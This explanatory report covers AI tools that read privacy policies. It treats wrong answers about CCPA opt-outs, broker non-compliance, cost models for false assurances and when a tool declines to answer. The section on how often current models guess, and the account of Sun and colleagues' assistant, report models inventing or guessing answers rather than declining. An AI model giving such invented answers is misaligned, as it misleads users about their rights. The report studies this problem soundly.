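| Opt-out | False assurance | "You can stop the shop from selling your data." | The user lives in Ohio, and the shop ignores opt-outs from there. | Fills in the form and believes that the sales have stopped |
| Opt-out | Missed right | "The shop doesn't sell data, so there is nothing to opt out of." | It shares browsing data for targeted advertising. | Leaves the sharing on |
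| Opt-out | Wrong scope | "Nobody else will get your data." | The courier and the card processor still will. | Orders something they would rather keep private |
| Opt-out | Wrong procedure | "Send a copy of your driving licence." | The shop can't demand proof of identity for an opt-out. | Gives up, or hands over a document that the shop doesn't need |

Users discover some of these errors without checking the policy. The Ohio customer who asks for a copy of their data learns from the refusal that the tool was wrong. People don't find out if they never ask, or if they opt out and assume that the courier no longer gets their address. A tool's makers will therefore hear about some kinds of error much more often than others, so complaints are a poor guide to which errors are common.

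### What "sale" and "sharing" mean

The right to opt out is the hardest of the three to explain, because California gives two ordinary words unusual meanings. A "sale" is a transfer of personal data to another company "for monetary or other valuable consideration", so it need not involve money. "Sharing" covers only transfers for advertising that targets people based on what they do across different websites, whether or not anyone pays.

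The invented shop might pass on customers' data in three ways:

- It sells their addresses to a catalogue company. This is a sale.
- It lets an advertising network record what they look at, so that the network can show them related advertisements on other sites. This is sharing, and it is probably also a sale if the shop gets something valuable in return.
- It gives their addresses to a courier whose contract allows it to use them only for deliveries. This is neither, because the courier is a "service provider".

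An opt-out stops the first two and leaves the third alone.

Companies do not apply the definitions consistently. *Fighting the Fog* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 policies from the most popular US websites. Forty-seven denied selling personal data, 26 acknowledged that some of their advertising or other sharing might count as a sale, 3 said plainly that they sold data, and 10 didn't address the question. But 34 of the 47 that denied selling data also described advertising practices, some apparently much like those that other companies called sales. LinkedIn's policy said the company did not sell data and so had no opt-out.

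A single policy can also seem to contradict itself about data sales. O'Connor, Nurwono and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous*, surveyed 500 leading US websites and noticed that many made a general statement that they did not sell data, then admitted in a section on the CCPA that they did under that law's definition. The researchers therefore relied only on statements that referred to the CCPA. An automated reader should do the same when it answers questions from Californians.

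The public finds the definitions difficult too. Chen and colleagues showed each of 364 adult Californians extracts from one of nine policies and asked what the company could do with their data. Three experts in privacy law and practice had agreed on the correct answers. According to Birrell and colleagues' summary of the study, only 30.5% to 61.1% of the Californians correctly identified what an opt-out of sale covers.

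That range leaves out the question that people found easiest, in which a company would give a name and address to an advertising firm for a share of the revenue. For that question, 80% recognised that an opt-out would probably stop the sharing. When the company would get no revenue, only 31% to 39% agreed with the experts that it could probably continue sharing after an opt-out. Many of the others overestimated the opt-out, thinking that it covered this exchange too or sharing of every kind.

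The general public may understand less than the survey's respondents did, since 74% of respondents had a degree, compared with 35% of Californians. More than half of the respondents had heard of the CCPA, but only about 6% of their explanations mentioned it or another Californian law.

The law has also moved closer to what people expected, because in January 2023, after the survey, the opt-out was extended to cover sharing for targeted advertising as well as sales. In one version of the survey question, the advertising firm would use the person's name and address to show them advertisements on other sites. People who thought an opt-out would prevent this were wrong in 2021 but would probably be right today. A language model that relied on older articles about the CCPA could give the outdated answer.

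"You can opt out of the sale of your data" is accurate but unhelpful, because many users will misjudge what opting out stops. A tool could explain that a Californian can stop the invented shop from selling their data or passing it on for targeted advertising, but that the courier and card processor will still receive what they need. Privy's note on opting out similarly explains that the right is different from unsubscribing from marketing emails and applies even when no money changes hands.

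### Requests that companies ignore

Even a user who gets a perfect answer about their rights depends on the company to act on their request. Van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Let My Data Go* with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. They set out to contact all 535 brokers registered in California in late 2025. They invented two people, one to request deletion and the other to opt out, and sent requests through each broker's form or by email.

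Many requests never got through because brokers had broken forms or demanded information that the researchers couldn't or wouldn't invent, such as social security numbers, and 45 brokers gave no way to request deletion. The researchers succeeded in submitting 322 deletion requests and 358 opt-outs. Of the brokers that received a deletion request, 70% never reported the outcome, although California requires them to. Another 2.5% reported that they had deleted the person's data, although the person named in the request did not exist.

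When asked to opt someone out, 22% of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which the rules forbid, and another 39% asked for more information than they seemed to need. California recently fined Ford $375,703 over a similar practice. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people.

Brokers can't have held any data about an invented person, so the study could test their replies and procedures but not whether they delete real records. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how many brokers kept data they should have deleted. Some brokers may have counted the confirmation page on their form as a reply, which would be reasonable if they deleted data immediately. Until the end of 2026, the CCPA's right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person, and brokers get most of theirs elsewhere. Some might therefore have had grounds to refuse a real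 request, but they would still have had to reply.

In one study of mobile apps that Birrell and colleagues cite, 19% to 28% of the apps failed to handle a GDPR access request within 30 days. They also cite research in which a third of attempts to delete an account were never completed. Data brokers are probably worse than most companies at handling such requests, since the people in their files are not their customers.

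The work would deter most people. The deletion requests took about 25 hours and the opt-outs about 20, even though the two researchers who sent them were computer science students in their twenties. California's new central platform spares residents much of this work with data brokers, but residents still have to send separate requests to other companies.

A user whose request goes unanswered has few options. The CCPA lets Californians sue only over certain data breaches, but they can complain about other violations to the Attorney General or the state's privacy agency. A tool that helps users send requests could make complaining easier by working out the deadlines. If a shop receives a deletion request and an opt-out on 1 December 2026, it has until 22 December to act on the opt-out and until 15 January to answer the deletion request, unless it gives notice that it needs another 45 days.

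## What a wrong answer costs the user

Most scores for automated readers count every error equally, but some errors harm users far more than others. If a chatbot wrongly says that a shop will give customers a copy of their data, a customer who asks for one and is refused has lost a few minutes. A customer who buys something sensitive because the chatbot wrongly said the shop would erase the record can't undo the purchase. A tool can therefore be worth using for one question and not for another, and sometimes it should decline to answer.

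### A simple cost model

The cost of getting an answer is the time it takes plus the harm it does if it is wrong, averaged over many such questions:

expected cost = time + (chance of a false assurance × its cost) + (chance of a missed right × its cost)

It makes sense to compare a tool with what the person would do without it. Most people would skip the policy. Skipping it takes no time, but they still act on some assumption, such as that the company will delete their data if they ask. Reading a typical policy unaided takes about ten minutes and doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as Chen and colleagues' survey of Californians showed. Asking a tool takes perhaps a minute, but the user then suffers the consequences of its errors.

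A false assurance can do more harm than a missed right. A missed right usually leads the user to do nothing, which leaves them about where they would have been without the tool. They lose the value of the right, but they can often still claim it once they learn of the mistake. A false assurance encourages the user to go ahead, by handing over data or skipping a precaution, and the harm has no such limit because it depends on what they do next.

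A false assurance does little harm if the user discovers the error before giving anything up. When a model misses an opt-out, the harm can grow each time the user's data is sold, because opting out later doesn't retrieve the data that other companies already have.

The cost also depends on how sensitive the data is and whether the user can undo the step, as these invented examples show.

| Data | After a false assurance | After a missed right |
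|---|---|---|
| Card number | A customer saves their card with a shop that won't erase it. The bank can issue a new number. | The number stays on file until the customer asks again or the card expires. |
| Income and debts | A user fills in a loan-comparison form, and the site passes the figures on. The user can't get them back, but they go out of date. | The site keeps passing on figures that the user could have told it not to sell. |
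| Health | A user reads about a chronic illness on a site that tells advertisers. What the advertisers infer may stay true for life. | The site shares every later visit too. |
| A child's name, school and photos | A parent uploads them and expects to erase them later. The child had no say and lives with the result longest. | They stay on the company's computers, although the parent could have had them erased. |

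A tool often can't determine how much harm a wrong answer would do. "Can I have my data deleted?" might come from someone closing an old account, who risks one refused request, or from someone about to upload a medical file, who might later be unable to get it deleted.

### One thousand policies

Suppose 800 of 1,000 privacy policies grant a right to deletion, and a tool answers "yes" or "no" for each. Its recall is 0.81 and its precision is 0.98, roughly the averages Sun and colleagues reported for Privy across all rights.

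1. With a recall of 0.81, the tool finds 0.81 × 800 = 648 of the policies that grant deletion and misses the other 152.
2. With a precision of 0.98, those 648 make up 98% of its "yes" answers. It therefore says "yes" about 661 times, and about 13 of those answers are wrong.
3. It says "no" about the remaining 339 policies. Since 152 of them do grant deletion, 45% of the "no" answers are wrong.

| The tool's answer | Policy grants deletion | Policy does not | Share of answers that are right |
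|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 648 | 13 | 98% |
| "No" | 152 | 187 | 55% |

A user can rely on this tool's "yes", but its "no" is right only slightly more than half the time, a difference that its overall accuracy of 83.5% doesn't show. Someone who read the policy only after a "no" would read 339 policies instead of 1,000 and could find most of the 152 rights the tool missed.

The 45% depends on Privy's recall and on the share of policies that grant the right. Recall for deletion alone may be higher than 0.81, because most of the rights Privy missed were minor ones. With a recall of 0.95, about 18% of the "no" answers would be wrong. At the original error rates, 79% of the "no" answers would be wrong if 950 of the 1,000 policies granted the right, and 17% if only 500 did. A "no" is therefore least reliable for rights that almost every policy includes. Even when a "no" is correct, the law may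 give the user a right that the policy leaves out.

The same scores affect users differently when the question is about a practice they want to avoid. Suppose 800 of the policies disclose sharing data with advertisers. The tool's "yes, it shares" is then right 98% of the time, but 152 of its 339 "no" answers are false assurances. In both cases, the answer to check is the one the tool gives when it finds no mention of the practice.

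The deletion example can also be used to compare the tool with the alternatives. The table is based on the assumptions that an unaided reader gets nine in ten answers right and takes ten minutes per policy, and that the tool takes one minute.

| Approach | Missed rights | False assurances | Time for 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reading, and assuming that deletion is available | 0 | 200 | none |
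| Not reading, and assuming that it isn't | 800 | 0 | none |
| Reading unaided | 80 | 20 | 167 hours |
| Using the tool | 152 | 13 | 17 hours |

The tool is a clear improvement for people who assume that they have no rights. With it, they miss 648 fewer rights, but they receive 13 false assurances and spend a minute on each policy.

For people who assume that they can have their data deleted, the tool prevents 187 false assurances but causes 152 missed rights. Leaving time aside, it helps them only if a false assurance does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a missed right. Someone who wants to leave a shop that already has their data risks only a refusal by requesting deletion, so they are better off sending the request without using the tool. Someone deciding whether to give the shop their data has more to lose from a false assurance and is better off using the tool.

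Reading policies unaided leads to 72 fewer missed rights than using the tool, but it also leads to 7 more false assurances and takes 150 more hours. That is over two extra hours of reading for each additional right noticed, which is too much for most shops' policies but could be reasonable for the policy of a clinic or a child's school.

### When a tool should decline to answer

A tool that can decline has a third option besides "yes" and "no". Suppose that a right answer costs the user nothing, and let *p* be the probability that the tool's answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a wrong answer. Declining has a fixed cost, such as the ten minutes that the user now spends reading the policy. Answering is cheaper only if

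*p* > 1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as declining to answer, the tool should answer only when it is more than 95% sure (1 − 1/20). The threshold falls to 80% if a wrong answer is 5 times as harmful, and rises to 99% if it is 100 times as harmful.

If a refusal costs the user 1 and a wrong answer costs 20, the tool in the example should keep its "yes" answers, which are right 98% of the time, and replace every "no" with a refusal. Its 165 wrong answers originally cost 3,300. After the change, 13 wrong answers cost 260, and refusing 339 questions, a third of the total, costs 339. The combined cost is 599, less than a fifth of the original.

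By the same reasoning, adding retrieval to PRISMe was worthwhile if a flawed answer harms the user more than about three times as much as a refusal does. Freiberger and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced flawed answers but made PRISMe decline 42% of questions.

The wording of a refusal affects how much it burdens or misleads the user. PRISMe's new reply to questions that went beyond the policy was "The privacy policy does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question." If PRISMe gives the same reply when its own search has failed, it wrongly implies that the policy lacks the answer, and a user who asked about a right may conclude that they don't have it. A refusal that quoted the nearest relevant passage would save the user some reading. Because such a refusal is less of a burden, a tool that offers it should require more confidence before answering, and so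 decline more often.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify something, and how its refusals and errors trade off. Researchers now call the ability to refuse a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that on a question with two possible answers, declining makes sense only if it is less than half as harmful as an error, because a coin toss is right half the time.

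For yes-or-no questions, the rule sets one threshold for answering "yes" and another for answering "no". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and declines in between. Whether the probability is 88% or 96% doesn't affect the answer.

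The tool can require more confidence for one answer than for the other. Suppose a wrong "yes" about deletion does 20 units of harm, a wrong "no" does 5 and declining to answer does 1. The tool should then say "yes" only when the probability that "yes" is correct is above 95%, but it can say "no" when that probability is below 20%. For a question about sharing with advertisers, a wrong "no" is the false assurance, so the harms would be reversed and the tool could say "yes" above 80% but "no" only below 5%. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds can help when some mistakes are worse than others, but that setting them takes more data.

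### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

The rule works only if the tool's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If only 80% of those answers are right, each has an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 1 for declining, even though the tool is following the rule.

Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. In practice, a tool has to estimate them, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule is then no longer appropriate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* likewise shows that errors in the estimates stop the rule from giving the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images.

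The remedy is to set the threshold by experiment. A developer can run the tool on policies with known answers, try different thresholds and keep the one that causes the least total harm. The scores don't have to be true probabilities for this to work, as long as higher scores reliably go with better answers. A chatbot's statement that it is "95% sure" is also generated text, so developers can't rely on it until someone has checked such statements against results.

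A system can also estimate confidence without asking the model for a number. The survey describes systems that give the same case to several models, or to one model more than once with slight changes to the input. Disagreement among the answers is a reason to decline to answer. A user can do something similar by asking two chatbots or rewording the question. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because models can share a mistake.

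Even better models will need to decline to answer some questions. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish inputs unlike anything in the training data, where more training can help, from ambiguous inputs, where it may not. For example, if a shop's policy states only that it "may" share email addresses, more training will not enable a model to determine whether the shop actually does.

### How often current models guess

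Some of the leading models of late 2026 often guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on questions it can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

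The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model gets wrong or declines, so how often a user sees a wrong answer also depends on how many questions the model gets right. Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly. It answered 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, or about 5% of the total, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and only 2% wrongly, so about 96% of its answers were right.

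If a refusal costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 20, the total cost over 100 questions would be about 92 with Argon and 130 with Carbon. Argon, which knows less, would be the better choice as long as a wrong answer costs more than about five times as much as a refusal. A model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would have to know about 92% of the answers for 95% of the answers it gives to be right.

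These rates do not carry over directly to privacy policies. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test consists of 3,000 questions that models answer without tools, so it measures what they remember. A chatbot given the policy can look up the answer. The tendency to guess matters more when the policy doesn't address the question, when the page didn't load, or when the user asks about the law. A more direct test would remove the deletion clause from a real policy, ask the chatbot about deletion, and count how often it invented an answer.

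### How large a test has to be

A tool's makers can't claim a low error rate from a small test. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no errors in 300 cases therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. When a test finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that a tool meets the 95% accuracy threshold takes 59 cases without an error, and showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. If the test finds one error, it takes about 470 cases to support a rate below 1%.

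Most published tests of answers and advice are smaller than that. The last column shows the highest error rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Cases | Errors | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers about the mock policy (Pałka and colleagues) | 9 | 3 | 66% |
| Privy's directions for opting out (Sun and colleagues) | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| TermSight's invented scenarios (Huang and colleagues) | 113 | 1 | 4.1% |
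| Privy's labels for rights (Sun and colleagues) | 145 | 2 | 4.3% |
| Hallucinations in PRISMe's answers with retrieval (Freiberger and colleagues) | 196 | 0 | 1.5% |

Even these limits are probably too optimistic, because the calculation treats every case as independent. Privy's 145 labels came from only 14 websites, and a tool that misreads a policy once is likely to misread it again, as happened with Airbnb's. The relevant sample size for predicting how Privy would do on a new website is closer to 14 than to 145.

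Labelling tests on OPP-115 can be much larger, with thousands of segments, although the law students' disagreements rule out a result with no errors.

A 1% error rate may be too high for a popular tool, because it can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks about the same policy.

A test needs enough cases of each kind of answer. Checking 300 "yes" answers about deletion is fairly quick, since the tool can quote the passage it relied on and a person can judge it in a minute. A "no" has no passage to quote, so checking one means reading the whole policy. At the rates in the example, a researcher would need to run the tool on about 885 policies to collect 300 "no" answers, then spend about 50 hours reading the policies behind them. Testing precision therefore takes much less time than finding missed rights.

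## How people use and rely on the tools

The harm a wrong answer does depends on whether the user believes it and what they do next. In studies, people who used automated readers liked the tools, felt better informed and, in one experiment, scored higher on a short quiz. There is much less evidence that people notice the tools' mistakes or handle their data differently afterwards.

### Four outcomes that studies often blur

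Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that the invented shop never shares email addresses, when in fact it shares them with advertisers unless customers opt out. A study could measure four things:

- **Feeling informed:** the customer reports that they now understand the policy.
- **Understanding correctly:** the customer can answer questions about the policy correctly.
- **Noticing errors:** the customer realises that the chatbot is wrong, for instance by opening the policy.
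- **Acting differently:** the customer does something they would not otherwise have done, such as opting out or using a spare email address.

This customer would probably feel informed and might even give the shop their main address as a result. That would count as a success in a satisfaction survey, although the customer has misunderstood the policy and missed the error.

### Sun and colleagues' experiment

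The best evidence on understanding comes from Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025), in *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management Through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, a separate project from Privy. They randomly assigned 100 people either to read a privacy policy directly or to use an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 50 in each group. The assistant answered questions, but it also summarised the policy and pointed out ways to opt out, so people didn't need to know what to ask.

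| Average | Read the policy | Used the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Time taken | 15.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Mental demand (0 to 10) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in managing privacy (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 4.4 |

The gain in understanding is far too large to be due to chance, but the quiz was short and easy. Its three questions covered what data the company collected, whether it shared data with third parties and what rights users had. Two included "all of the above" as an option, which is a good guess for anyone who knows how big websites operate. None covered exceptions, deadlines or how long the company keeps data.

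The assistant may have been weak on those details. In a labelling test in the same paper, GPT-4o-mini found only 16% of the OPP-115 passages on data retention and 43% of those on user choice, though these figures are lowered by a rule that it could name only one category per passage. Users' quiz scores would not have suffered if the assistant had never mentioned retention.

Trust also rose sharply, but it is unclear how much of it the assistant deserved. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes invented answers in their question-answering test, even under strict instructions. They did not test whether participants noticed mistakes, or report whether those who got quiz questions wrong were less confident than the others. If they were just as confident, the assistant had made some people more confident in false beliefs.

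The paper's reported effect of the assistant on time taken, relative to the variation within each group, is also about half what its own averages and spreads imply. This inconsistency doesn't threaten the conclusion, because correcting it would favour the assistant, but it does suggest some carelessness in the reporting.

### Four kinds of PRISMe user

Freiberger and colleagues interviewed the 22 people who tried PRISMe, with its smiley ratings and chat window. All of them rarely or never read privacy policies. The researchers described four kinds of user, based on the interviews and on records of what people clicked and asked.

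| Kind of user | People | How they used PRISMe |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted explorers | 7 | Arrived with some knowledge, asked their own detailed questions and wanted evidence from the policy |
| Balanced explorers | 8 | Often began with a suggested question, then asked their own |
| Novice explorers | 4 | Knew little about privacy and relied heavily on suggested questions |
| Minimalistic users | 3 | Looked at the ratings and summary, asked a few questions and stopped |

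One of the minimalistic users asked only four questions, while the most active participant, a balanced explorer, asked 46.

People who look only at the overall rating are the most exposed to errors, partly because of how PRISMe calculates it. The model scores a policy from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the smiley is green if the average is above 3. A policy with scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 averages 3.8 and gets a green smiley, even if the 1 is for selling data. Four participants were confused to see a green smiley next to an alert about a serious problem, an alert that someone who looked only at the smiley would have missed.

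The rating also has weaknesses that the chat no longer has. Reassuring language in a policy can raise the rating, and PRISMe may calculate it from a partly downloaded policy without warning the user. Freiberger and colleagues later added retrieval, but it made only the chat more reliable, so it didn't help people who rely on the rating, who were already the most exposed to errors.

Freiberger and colleagues expect targeted explorers to be the safest and novices to be vulnerable too, because novices tend to trust the tool. This is plausible. One targeted explorer suspected that PRISMe was making things up, and a balanced explorer doubted that some of its statements came from the policy. But the researchers didn't test this by planting errors and counting who caught them, and groups of three or four people would have been too small to show much anyway.

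Participants reported that PRISMe made them more aware of privacy, and one said the sad face affected them emotionally. Freiberger and colleagues warn, however, that greater awareness does not reliably change behaviour. Six participants mentioned the difficulty of changing habits, and eight said other considerations mattered to them as much as privacy or more. One of those eight had also said, "I can imagine that I would be more careful".

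The study had no comprehension test and no comparison group, so it is mainly evidence about feeling informed.

### Warnings at the moment of sharing

CLEAR, another browser extension, detects when a person is about to give an AI service personal details such as an email address. It then shows the relevant lines of the service's privacy policy and lists three risks of sharing (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen people tried it with ChatGPT and 15 with Google's Gemini inside Gmail. Each person did a task without CLEAR, then a similar one with it.

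Before using CLEAR, people tended to think only the AI company would see their data. Afterwards they also named suppliers, affiliates and government agencies. Nine of the 13 ChatGPT users wanted to delete the personal details from their prompt or replace them with fake ones. Several others chose to send their real details anyway, and one said, "It wouldn't stop me from using ChatGPT."

The prompts contained the names and addresses of invented people, so these reactions describe what participants said they would do with their own data. CLEAR prompts its language model to list the three most critical risks every time, so it produces three warnings even when the risks are small. Participants were more worried afterwards, but the study didn't measure whether they were worried about the right things.

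People can be well informed about a risk and still choose a precaution that doesn't work. In the Gmail study, 11 of the 15 participants intended to be more careful about including sensitive details in their prompts, but Chen and colleagues point out that this would not have protected details in the emails themselves, because Gemini could read those directly.

### What people can and can't catch

Users can correct a tool's answer only if they understand the policy better than the tool does. In *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability* (2025), Mori, Ito and colleagues compared how well people and language models understand privacy policies. They wrote a policy in Japanese for a fictional step-counting app, then four more versions with common obstacles such as double negatives, technical terms and missing information. Each of 449 people read one version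 and answered seven questions about it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same questions about all five versions.

People answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 85.2% correctly. The paper gives 85.2% as the average for the models, but its detailed results put the average of all three models at about 80%. Some human errors were oversights. Even with the clearest version of the policy, only 55% of people correctly identified the app's security measures, although the policy used almost the same words as the answer options.

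GPT-4o usually got five of the 35 combinations of policy and question wrong. Most people got the same five wrong.

In one of the five cases, the policy listed the data it collected in one section and its purposes in another, without connecting them, so the correct answer was that nobody could tell which data served which purpose. All three models connected them anyway. Most people did too, and only 6.5% answered correctly. Someone who checked a model's answer against that policy would probably have accepted the wrong answer.

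The marking is debatable in two of the other cases. Mori and colleagues marked GPT-4o wrong for replying that the purpose was unclear, but the policy mentioned only "basic functions", and many lawyers would consider the reply sensible. The models date from mid-2024. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be even harder for an ordinary reader to spot.

### The case against simpler disclosures

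An older study gives reason to doubt that better explanations change what people do. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether the recommended ways of simplifying a privacy notice work. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, they asked people about risky sexual behaviour in a survey presented as supporting research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents first saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice, except for a control group, who saw a blank screen. One version followed all the recommendations, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, and another followed none.

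Simplifying the privacy notice had "little or no effect" on how well people understood it, what rights they expected to have or how much they were willing to reveal. The clearest version said outright that the researchers would sell the data and give it to insurance companies. Chilton said people were pleased with this policy, and so was the group that had seen a blank screen. Because Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures fail, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data, so that readers would have less reason to suspect them of shaping the result.

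Careful reading may not help either. The law school also describes an experiment in which Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz showed 1,441 Americans extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition or Google's scanning of emails. Some participants saw vague wording and others explicit wording. The wording made no measurable difference to their views, although there was evidence that they had read closely. Many believed they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when the text was too vague to show that they had. Strahilevitz suggests that laypeople rely on experience and assume companies are allowed to do such things.

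Some evidence is more encouraging. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran six online experiments on contract terms for the British government, cites earlier research suggesting that better presentation can improve comprehension.

### Do interactive tools escape this result?

Language models probably do help people understand privacy policies when the user has a question. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents hadn't asked for a privacy notice and had to get past one to complete a survey. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a shop sells their data wants to know, and gets an answer to that question instead of a page covering all the shop's data practices.

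Sun and colleagues' experiment supports this only in part. Both groups had to study a policy and take a quiz, and the group without the assistant spent nearly 16 minutes on the task, which almost nobody does in ordinary life. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant helps people who are already paying attention, while Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result may be largely about people who aren't. PRISMe's smiley appears on every site whether or not the user wants it, so users may come to ignore it as they do other notices.

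The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The most encouraging result is in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026), which tested a similar tool in scenarios where people had to decide whether to accept a service's terms or disclose data. Those with the assistant understood more and were more likely to avoid practices that conflicted with preferences they had stated beforehand. Comparing choices with stated preferences is a good test, since a person who doesn't mind advertising has no reason to opt out of it. But asking people about their privacy preferences just before the test could make them follow those preferences more closely.

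| Study | Feeling informed | Understanding correctly | Noticing errors | Acting differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Ratings | Three-question quiz | Not measured | Not measured |
| Freiberger and colleagues | Ratings and interviews | Not measured | A few remarks in interviews | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings and interviews | People's own accounts, before and after | Not measured | Stated intentions |
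| *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* | Perceived effort | Questionnaire | Not measured | Choices in scenarios |
| Ben-Shahar and Chilton | Satisfaction | Questions about the notice | No tool to check | Willingness to reveal sensitive facts |

A field trial could supply the missing evidence. It would offer the tool to some people at random and leave the rest to do what they normally do, which is mostly to click "accept". The results would have to include everyone who was offered the tool, because people who keep using a privacy tool for weeks are likely to have cared about privacy already.

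Behaviour is the most important outcome, but measuring it needs a large sample. If 5% of people opted out of data sales without the tool and 10% did with it, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sun and colleagues had 50 in each group. A trial should also check that the opt-outs worked, because companies ignore many requests. Chen and colleagues plan a more limited trial, in which people will use CLEAR as they normally would for two weeks and take knowledge tests before and after.

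To measure whether people notice errors, researchers have to know where the errors are. They could plant a few, such as an answer that omits an opt-out, and correct them before they cause harm. They would also have to count the correct answers that people rejected, because otherwise a tool that made its users doubt everything would look like a success. Researchers could also log whether people check answers at all. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a browser extension to record the mouse movements of 77 people working with GPT-4 and to monitor when they switched to another window. A similar extension could record whether people open the policy after getting an answer.

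### Citations, confidence labels and warnings

Over-reliance means accepting a tool's answer when it is wrong. Developers usually try to prevent it by adding sources, expressions of doubt or warnings, but there is little evidence that these make people check the answer.

The largest body of data comes from ordinary chatbot conversations on all subjects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. When users replied to a claim that they could have checked, they asked for evidence or disputed it 28.7% of the time. That figure includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which only send the question back to the model that may have made the mistake, so it doesn't measure how often users checked claims successfully. The records also don't show whether people clicked on sources or looked elsewhere.

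About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the program that detected appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time and the saved conversations may have lost some links. An answer that begins "according to the privacy policy" can sound sourced without giving the user anything to check.

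Users were slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. If they normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 11 for every 100 accepted when the answers sounded unsure. The wording may not be the cause, since models may express more doubt about the kinds of questions that people check anyway.

Experiments have produced mixed results. Biswas and Lin cite work in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and other work in which citations increased trust even when they supported the claim poorly. Explanations can make people rely on a tool more without improving their decisions. Making people think before they accept an answer may reduce over-reliance, but it requires extra effort, which most people wanted to avoid by asking a chatbot.

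Trusting a model less doesn't necessarily make people more careful with its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about academic papers that matched each claim in an answer with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on its answers didn't change significantly. A study of that size could easily miss a modest change, but makers of these tools can't assume that a sceptical user will check.

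For privacy policies, the most promising approach is to quote the relevant passage next to the answer, so that users can check it in a few seconds. This helps when the answer is "yes", but when it is "no" there is no passage to quote, and a calibrated confidence label would be more useful.

### Who benefits

Automated readers could narrow the gap between experts and other people in understanding privacy policies. In Mori and colleagues' study, people with a background in IT, administration or law did better than others on a question that depended on knowing the term "ISO 27001", a security standard. All three models answered it correctly every time. A model that can explain the term would help people who don't know it more than it would help experts. Novices who used PRISMe described a similar benefit. PRISMe also accepted questions that were misspelled, written in different languages or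 spoken aloud.

But a chatbot also works better for people who know what to ask. Dewri got better answers about IEEE's policy by adding the word "explicitly", which most people would not think to do. PRISMe's targeted explorers already knew something about privacy, so they asked for evidence, and this also protected them from errors. Freiberger and colleagues acknowledge that having to find the right question or setting may favour people with higher literacy. Suggested questions help, and Sun and colleagues' assistant raises the main points itself, but in both cases the tool's makers decide what a novice hears about.

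Customers who can't read the language of a policy have a similar problem. A chatbot can explain an English policy in Vietnamese, and some customers may have no other way to learn what it says. But the passage they would need to check the answer against is in English. If the chatbot translates that passage too, they are relying on it for both the answer and the evidence.

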